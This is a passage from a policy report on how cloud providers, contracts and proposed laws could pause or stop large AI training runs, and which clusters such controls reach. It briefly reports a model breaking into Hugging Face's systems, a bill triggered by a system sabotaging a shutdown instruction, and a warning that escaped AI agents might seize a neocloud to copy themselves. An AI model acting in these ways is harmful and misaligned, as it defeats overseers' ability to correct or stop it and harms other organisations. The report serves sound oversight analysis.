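| Pause the job after saving its state | The training run | Probably within hours, if the customer cooperates | Yes, with almost no lost work |
| Suspend the account | Everything in the account, including work unrelated to training | At once | Yes, but users lose the customer's services in the meantime |
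| End the contract | All use, and possibly access to stored data | At once in some cases, otherwise after a notice period | Only with a new contract and free chips |

Lowering a customer's quota can shrink a large training run that is already under way. Machines already in use keep running, but some will fail, and a customer over its new limit can't start replacements. The developer then has to rearrange the job to run on fewer machines. This doesn't work for runs on AWS's Capacity Blocks, which don't count against the on-demand quota.

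Pausing a run does the least damage. Developers of large models regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and anything else needed to resume training. Suppose a developer with 2,048 H100s saves one every hour. If the provider shuts down the machines without warning, the developer loses at most an hour of work, worth about $9,200 at Nebius's price. With notice, the developer can save a checkpoint first and lose almost nothing. The provider usually can't save one itself, because tenant isolation keeps it out of the customer's memory.

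Cutting off a customer is also less effective if the customer has a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, because it can continue training elsewhere if it finds enough chips. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up about 810 gigabytes and fit on a single disk.

### What the contracts allow

AWS's standard customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, lets the company suspend all or part of a customer's service "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that one of several conditions applies. These include fraud, unpaid bills, insolvency, a serious breach of the agreement, a security risk to AWS or anyone else, and use that could expose AWS or others to legal liability.

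None of these conditions mentions the size or danger of an AI model. The one about security risks could well cover a model that breaks into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It would be harder to apply to a partly trained model that hasn't attacked anyone. The agreement also allows AWS to suspend customers but doesn't require it to, so AWS could let a dangerous training run continue without breaching the agreement.

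Providers can more easily act against customers who try to get around their quotas, because the agreement forbids using the service in a way intended to avoid usage limits. A company that opened extra accounts to get around its quota would risk suspension.

AWS can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately if a problem can't be fixed or to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities". A customer normally has 30 days after termination to retrieve its data, but this isn't guaranteed if AWS ends the agreement for cause or at a government's request. A developer that kept its only checkpoint on AWS could therefore lose the model.

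According to a 2024 version of its support guidance, Google usually emails a warning before it suspends a project, but may skip this if a violation creates a security emergency. Its acceptable-use policy bans, among other things, violating other people's legal rights. Either Google or the customer can end the contract if the other commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days of written notice, according to ConductAtlas, which records changes to companies' terms. Google can end the contract immediately if it reasonably decides that a customer's breach can't be fixed.

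Providers could fairly easily add rules about training to their standard terms. AWS can change its standard agreement by posting a new version, so it could require customers to declare any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP and treat a false declaration as a breach. But these rules might not bind the largest developers. Google's standard cloud terms, for example, don't apply to customers who have signed a separate "offline" agreement. A developer that spends billions of dollars has the bargaining power to negotiate its own suspension terms, and most such contracts are private.

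### Microsoft and Israel's Ministry of Defense

The best-documented recent case of a large provider cutting off a powerful customer concerns surveillance. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone calls intercepted from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibited such use and announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy.

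On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specified subscriptions of Israel's Ministry of Defense, including particular cloud storage and AI services. The review relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records contained evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. Smith wrote that Microsoft had never accessed the ministry's customer content, which would include any recordings of calls.

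This suggests that providers can enforce rules without reading customers' data. Microsoft connected a customer to prohibited use and switched off selected services while continuing its cybersecurity work for Israel. But the records were not enough to start the investigation. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. Similarly, a provider might find from billing records that a customer has used enough computing power for a huge training run, but learn only from an insider that the customer had skipped its safety tests.

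The process was also slow. Microsoft acted 50 days after the article appeared. In that time, a developer with 2,048 B200s at 40 per cent utilisation could complete about four-fifths of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.

The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, without waiting for the result, according to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said it planned to move the data to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. To stop a training run for good, a regulator would need to bind every provider that could host it.

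### Who has stopped a training run so far

No cloud provider appears to have publicly reported stopping a customer's training run for safety reasons. Developers imposed the known pauses on themselves. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, as the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

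The lack of cases is unsurprising, because providers have no general legal duty to look for dangerous runs and they earn money from every hour of training. They also can't easily judge the danger, because they don't normally test their customers' unfinished models.

In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two finished models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their skill at hacking, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*.

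### Proposals for a government power to stop training

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training above a set amount of computation. The paper compares it to income tax, where governments withhold some tax before workers are paid, then audit records and collect anything still owed. Similarly, customer checks and limits built into chips would block most forbidden runs in advance. Auditors would look for the rest in computing logs and supply chains, and regulators could fine data centres or seize chips.

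A cloud provider would have to verify its customers, keep logs for inspectors and use chips with built-in controls. The hardware might also shut down a large cluster remotely or automatically once it passed the limit, in which case the provider would not control the shutdown.

Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready and that governments have not agreed to such a system. It would also be hard to decide what the chips should count. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would be useless if each chip counted only its own operations. A limit on a whole cluster could stop work other than training, because the largest clusters can reach that total in a day by answering users' questions.

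Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November he extended the idea to training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes instead that government agencies, or organisations they license, test the most advanced models. The government could then block training or deployment when a model's abilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

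Parekh calls this close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a run even without an imminent danger. Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research on new capabilities. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. He has a possible conflict of interest, since he is Anthropic's chief executive and the thresholds would leave the company free to keep buying as much computing power as it can find.

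Cloud providers can't apply capability thresholds themselves, so under Amodei's plan they would probably wait for the agency's decision. If the agency blocked a run and the developer continued anyway, the provider could shut down the machines. Amodei also wants to end remote access from China to data centres, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026). That would require providers to refuse some customers, whatever those customers planned to train.

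Two bills in Congress would create narrower powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to limit or shut down a system after a serious incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, including a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, or unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

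| Proposal | When the government could act | What a cloud provider would probably have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Pause Button | A run would exceed a limit on computation | Use chips with built-in limits, verify customers, keep logs and accept remote shutdowns |
| Amodei's outline | A model's abilities pass a threshold without matching safeguards | Shut down a blocked run if the developer won't, and end remote access from China |
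| FRONTIER Act | A company's actions pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Stop supplying development that the commerce secretary has suspended |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident involves a powerful system already offered to others | Help the developer carry out the order, if it needs help |

The AI Kill Switch Act would have little effect on AI training. It covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned the company at least $500 million the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began in such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

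The system must also have cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices. At $4.50 an hour for an H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, $100 million buys about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three times the EU's threshold. If rental prices doubled, the bill would cover runs using half as much compute.

The FRONTIER Act applies to training, but its standard would be hard to meet early in a run, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Amodei's approach is better suited to stopping a model before it becomes dangerous, provided the agency can test the model at intervals during training.

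Neither bill is law, and the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might attract large majorities from both parties in the next Congress (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). But President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

### Mistakes and appeals

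Providers sometimes cut off customers by mistake. Google repeatedly suspended the cloud account of SSLMate, a small company that manages website security certificates, according to CIO Influence. The founder, Andrew Ayer, appealed after the latest suspension, and two days later he got an automated email saying that his company's access was completely suspended. Google restored it after he complained on social media. The suspensions were incomplete, since one SSLMate customer's connection kept working throughout.

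A mistake about a training run would cost far more. Renting 2,048 H100s costs about $220,000 a day at Nebius's price, and under its agreement AWS can keep charging a suspended customer. The agreement also excludes compensation for lost profits, lost data and unavailable services, and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months.

Software that detects training from power use and similar readings produces enough false alarms that it should never suspend a customer by itself. Google says an employee reviews each appeal and usually replies within two business days. That would be a reasonable standard if the reviewer had real authority to reverse the decision. For a large run, the reviewer should come from outside the provider, as Microsoft's reviewer did in 2025.

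Giving a customer notice before suspension also does little harm in most cases. AWS's service terms have given customers two business days to remove prohibited content before the company blocks it. A developer that needs 143 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP would complete about 1 per cent more of its run in two days. Suspension without notice makes sense in an emergency, such as when a model is attacking other computers or a customer is about to copy weights that it has no right to keep.

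### Cutting off a competitor

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX develop AI models and also rent computing power to rivals. If providers could stop training runs they considered unsafe, one of them might use that authority to delay a competitor's model.

Providers can cut off a rival without citing safety, though. AWS's standard agreement lets it drop a customer for any reason with 30 days' notice. From early 2027, SpaceX will be able to cancel its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. A power to suspend training runs on safety grounds would let providers act faster and with a respectable justification, and a suspension could damage the rival's reputation as well as its schedule.

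The opposite danger, that a provider will overlook a customer's violations, is probably greater. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and is one of its major suppliers, so it has strong reasons not to look for a violation. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the close ties between cloud companies and AI developers had already drawn inquiries from US and UK competition authorities. They expected their proposals to have a limited effect on competition because the measures would apply only to the largest providers and customers.

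Both problems become smaller if a regulator makes the final decision on whether to stop the run and gives its reasons. The provider could report what it knows about chip use to the regulator. In an emergency, the provider could pause the run first, but it would have to restart the machines if the regulator didn't confirm the pause within a few days.

### Political pressure

A regulator can misuse the power too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government is more likely to misuse a shutdown power than to stop an emergency with it. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

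AWS's agreement partly supports the first worry. AWS promises not to disclose a customer's content to a government unless the law or a binding order requires it, but it may end that customer's contract immediately to comply with a mere government request. An official who disliked a developer could therefore try to get it cut off without going to court or publishing a reason.

AWS could remove this weakness by requiring a binding order in both cases. Amodei similarly wants officials to follow a defined administrative process when they block training, so that they can't make what he calls arbitrary, secretive decisions.

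Requiring a court's approval in advance would be safer still, but approval could take too long for the largest clusters. In a week, a cluster with the computing power of 300,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent utilisation, could complete about a seventh of a training run the size of Grok 4's. It would be better to let the regulator order a short pause that ends automatically unless a judge extends it. The developer would keep its checkpoint and its place on the cluster while the judge considered the case.

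### Harm to unrelated services

Suspending a developer's whole account can stop more than a training run, because the same account may also host a chatbot, a customer database and software that a hospital depends on. Since Anthropic trains models and serves customers on the same pool of chips, shutting down one of its clusters might interrupt services unrelated to the run.

Providers can also suspend only part of a customer's service. AWS's agreement allows this for any part of its services, and Microsoft disabled only some of the ministry's subscriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act would require orders to be proportionate to the danger. A developer might first have to limit access or use less computing power, and it could move users to an earlier version of the model. It would also have to preserve the weights and notify affected users where possible.

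Stopping a particular training run is harder when the provider can't tell which machines are training and which are serving users. The regulator could order the developer to give up a set number of chips and let it choose which ones, but a developer determined to finish the run might shut down its chatbot instead. Someone inside the company would have to check that the run had stopped, such as the independent evaluators with employee-like access that Amodei wants the law to require. If the developer refused to let them in, the provider could still cut off the whole cluster.

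## Checking which large training runs the controls reach

A regulator can stop a training run through a cloud provider only if the developer depends on that provider. Several of the largest clusters belong to the companies that train models on them.

### The ten largest known clusters

Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would match their peak speed. The table covers the ten largest in Epoch's data for early June 2026. "Contract" means the user rents a dedicated cluster on negotiated terms.

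| How the user gets the chips | Cluster | H100 equivalents | Owner of the chips | User | Outside control, and who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns them | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | Meta | Meta | None |
| Owns them, but leases some out | Colossus 2 | 560,000 | SpaceX | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | None for SpaceXAI and Cursor; SpaceX could end Anthropic's contract |
| Probably owns them | Google Pryor (North) | 310,000 | Google | Unknown | None if the user is Google DeepMind |
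| Probably owns them | Google Columbus | 220,000 | Google | Unknown | None if the user is Google DeepMind |
| Contract | New Carlisle | 690,000 | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon, if Anthropic seriously breaches the contract |
| Contract | Stargate Abilene | 510,000 | Oracle | OpenAI | Oracle, on unknown terms |
| Contract | Colossus 1 | 280,000 | SpaceX | Anthropic | SpaceX, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
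| Contract for OpenAI; Microsoft owns them | Fairwater Wisconsin | 450,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | Microsoft could cut off OpenAI, on unknown terms |
| Contract for OpenAI; Microsoft owns them | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | Microsoft could cut off OpenAI, on unknown terms |
| Unknown | DayOne Nusajaya | 280,000 | Unknown | Unknown | The US cap, if the users include companies from China or other embargoed countries |

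Nothing public suggests that anyone got one of these clusters through an ordinary cloud account. Some of the contracts may include a formal quota, but a seller that has promised hundreds of thousands of chips has no reason to hold the customer to fewer. Nine of the ten sites are in the United States, where no law required a KYC check, and Amazon didn't need one to identify Anthropic as its customer. The US cap on rented computing power doesn't apply at those nine sites either.

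The tenth site, Nusajaya, is in Malaysia. A customer check and the legal cap could matter most there because so little is known about who uses the chips. Companies covered by the cap would exceed it if they used more than about 0.3 per cent of the site's computing power.

Epoch AI lists each site's current users, but an earlier user may have trained a particular model there. xAI, now SpaceX's AI division SpaceXAI, shows how quickly a developer can move out of a provider's reach. In 2024 it trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, which could have refused the order, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That September xAI switched on the first part of Colossus 1, and Epoch AI assumes that xAI kept the whole site for itself until May 2026, when it began leasing chips to Anthropic. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, therefore very probably used xAI's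 own chips, and no provider could have refused it.

Meta also uses its own hardware. It trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s and used 32,000 for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released. A rule that applied only to released models would not have covered the Behemoth run.

Smaller developers are more likely to rent, but they also sign contracts for large clusters. Reflection, which made the Beam model, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for chips. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, and at the same price per GPU, Reflection would get about 18,000. It isn't publicly known whether Reflection trained Beam on SpaceX's chips, or who owned the servers in Thailand that Moonshot used to train Kimi K3.

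Quotas on ordinary accounts affect much smaller runs. A first-time customer would have needed a provider's approval to rent, on demand, the 512 A100s used to train EngGPT2, but the run was far too small for the EU or California to treat the model as a special risk.

### Developers that are their own providers

The five American developers with the most computing power divide about evenly between owners and renters. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, with the range in which it is 90 per cent confident, were:

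| Developer | H100 equivalents | Range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | SpaceX |

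OpenAI and Anthropic had about 48 per cent of the total. The figures for Google and Meta involve much guesswork, because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses. Anthropic's figure relies partly on a leaked memo by OpenAI, a competitor. The estimate for OpenAI is firmer. Epoch AI calculated it from the electrical power OpenAI disclosed, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending came within 6 per cent of it.

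An outside quota works because the seller can refuse the buyer. When Meta trains a model on its own chips, there is no seller to refuse it. Meta rations its computing power internally because its AI lab competes for chips with the teams that handle post and ad recommendations. Google devotes about half of its AI computing power to its cloud business. But executives set these limits according to what they think will benefit the company, and can change them whenever they like.

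Customer checks and suspensions have the same weakness, since Meta would be judging its own case, with its own schedule and money at stake.

Companies that own chips also rent some. Meta has signed contracts worth $14.2 billion with CoreWeave, $10 billion with Google and $3 billion with Nebius. But these contracts give the providers little power over Meta. Epoch AI estimates that rented chips made up only about 9 per cent of the computing power of Meta's AI lab at the end of 2025, so if every provider had cut Meta off, the lab would still have had about 900,000 H100 equivalents.

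### What could replace the outside provider

The simplest substitute is a legal duty on the developer. The EU and California already apply their thresholds to whoever develops the model, so Google, Meta and SpaceX can't avoid them by owning their chips. Checking what these companies report is harder. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of verifying them.

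Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a company has. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite and drone images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate the site's capacity at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in August 2026. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster that size could repeat Grok 4's training in 13 days, but the estimate can't show what the chips were used for.

Meters inside the chips could show more, but neither new meters nor the counters already in H100s are ready for checking the clusters companies use now. In one design that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes, as many as 10,000 security blocks on each chip would count down a licensed allowance of computation. They would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. The paper cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that enough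 of the chips would come into use only after another four years. The H100's existing counters record operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's firmware can access them.

A government could also put conditions on chip sales, as the US does for exports. That would work better for Meta and SpaceX, which buy from Nvidia, than for Google, which gets about three-quarters of its own AI computing power from TPUs it designs. To reach Google, the conditions would have to cover the manufacture of TPUs as well as the sale of GPUs.

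For the next few years, independent auditors with access to the company's records are the most practical replacement. A company that divides a million chips among its teams has to track who has them. An auditor could add up the recorded chip-hours and compare the total with the company's declared training runs and with outside estimates of its capacity. If the records accounted for only 60 per cent of the chips at a site, the auditor would ask what the rest were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends a similar standard for hardware, modelled on international nuclear inspections, which aim to make tampering detectable rather than impossible.

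Unlike an outside provider, auditors can't switch anything off. A regulator would need the power to order the company to stop, and someone to enforce the order if it refused. Amazon can disconnect Anthropic from New Carlisle within minutes, but shutting down Prometheus against Meta's will would mean sending officials to the building or cutting its power.

### How many providers there are, and who can give them orders

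The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks 323 providers of rented GPUs, up from 209 in the previous edition of its ratings (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026, *ClusterMAX 3.0*). The figure of "more than 300" smaller providers that circulated in October 2026 probably comes from this count. But the ratings also include Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so the number of smaller providers is somewhat lower.

Other counts are higher. The market directory viabandwidth (2026) listed 588 GPU operators in July 2026, with capacity in 48 countries, but had verified only 157 of them as direct operators. A regulator that sent a questionnaire to all 588 might therefore hear from many companies that run no hardware of their own.

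The largest runs involve far fewer companies. In early June, 30 of the sites in Epoch AI's data had at least the 71,000 H100 equivalents needed for a run the size of Grok 4's. Nine companies owned the chips at 29 of these sites: Alibaba, Amazon, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. The thirtieth site was Nusajaya. The list is incomplete, because the data covered only about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power even in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Still, a regulator concerned with runs of this size would have to deal with perhaps a few dozen companies rather than hundreds.

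The small providers matter more at the EU's threshold, because about 1,400 H100s are enough to reach it. These providers are also easier to break into. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in September 2026 that AI agents that escape human control might take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. Quotas and customer checks don't limit anyone who gets control of the provider's own systems.

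Some neoclouds are becoming large. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026). The Nscale commitment roughly equals Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft. Martina Raveni of the research firm GlobalData warns that neoclouds depend on borrowing and may fail to deliver what they have sold if lenders pull back. She expects weaker ones to merge or find a buyer. This would shorten the regulator's list but could leave it unclear who holds a failed provider's customer records.

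The location of the site and the nationality of the companies involved give a fair idea of which governments can give orders to each provider, though no public register lists them. The host country can send inspectors or cut the power. The provider's home country can give orders to its head office, and the developer's home country can give orders to the developer. The US also has influence over anyone who needs American chips.

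| Site | H100 equivalents | Owner of the chips | User | Governments best placed to give orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | 280,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Malaysia |
| Zhangbei, China | 130,000 | Alibaba | Alibaba | China |
| Batam, Indonesia | 84,000 | Oracle | Unknown | Indonesia and the US |
| Sines, Portugal | 32,000 | Nscale, a British company | Microsoft | Portugal, the EU, the UK and the US |
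| Stargate UAE | 250,000, expected in December 2026 | G42, an Emirati company | OpenAI | The United Arab Emirates and the US |

The US could order training to stop at nine of the ten largest clusters in Epoch AI's data without another country's help, provided US law gave it the power. It has no such power over Alibaba's site in Zhangbei. China's largest sites are much smaller, though. Huawei's data centre in Horinger has only 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power, according to Epoch AI. The US doesn't currently require a licence for training on any of the biggest clusters within its reach.

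### Does more training still mean a more capable model?

Training thresholds use computation as a stand-in for a model's capabilities, an approach that fits Grok 4 poorly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. One suggested explanation is that xAI lacked some of its competitors' improvements in training methods.

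The link between training computation and benchmark scores is also hard to test, because developers often keep their training computation secret. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus was trained with 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it inferred that figure from the model's benchmark scores. Such an estimate can't be evidence that more computation produces better scores, because it relies on that assumption.

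Of the newer sources of progress, reinforcement learning is the easiest to include in a threshold. The EU counts it towards the total, so a developer can't escape the law by moving computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also teaches models to make better use of extra time on a problem. This lets a developer improve the answers by running more computation whenever someone uses the model, and no existing threshold counts that computation.

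Goemans and colleagues call this improvement "inference gain" and give examples. One technique helped Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Ansari suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model makes many attempts or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but if they are right, a developer could produce the ability with a tenth of the training compute set by the EU's threshold.

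Extra computation during use is also getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The US limit on rented computing power covers some of this use, but it would hardly affect someone using Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a single ordinary GPU.

People can also make a model more capable without more training by giving it better tools. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Goemans and colleagues point out that once people know how to build such a system, the method spreads freely. They also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining computation would have. If someone adapts a finished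 model in this way, the developer's training records won't show the improvement.

A threshold for each model also leaves out most of the computation used to discover how to train it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating data and other research. A competitor that learns which methods worked could repeat the result for much less and might never cross the threshold. The estimate covers one company in one year, so the share may be quite different elsewhere.

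### Thresholds as a first filter

Thresholds are still useful if they are used only to decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, when there is no model yet for a regulator to test. The largest runs still come from a small number of companies. If a model like Grok 4 exceeds the threshold and turns out to be unremarkable, the developer has spent some time on tests and the regulator has learned something useful.

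The other sources of progress often build on large models rather than replace them. When developers gave earlier models more time to reason, it didn't help much. Goemans and colleagues expect complicated systems of tools and agents to benefit more from a strong underlying model than a weak one. They want governments to keep rules based on the model and add controls on systems, companies, agents and cloud services. Ansari likewise considers training thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

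A fixed threshold will still go out of date. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly, which would keep the number of models it covers manageable. But training a model to a given dangerous ability takes less computation each year, which is an argument for lowering the threshold.

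Both arguments are sound because they concern different aims. A regulator that wants to find the few most advanced models should raise the threshold as the leading developers use more computation. To catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, the regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold until a huge number of harmless models were covered too. It would do better to use the threshold to find the most advanced models and to test for the dangerous ability directly.

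Regulators could also apply a threshold to a developer's total computing power, which would cover experiments, reinforcement learning and the running of finished models. SpaceXAI had the least computing power of the five large American developers at the end of 2025, yet at 40 per cent utilisation its chips could have done nearly 16 runs the size of Grok 4's in a year. A rule for companies with more than, say, 100,000 H100 equivalents would cover all five, however they divided their work and whether they owned or rented their chips. It would miss a small group that adapted someone else's finished model, so it could not replace tests of what models and the systems built on them can do.
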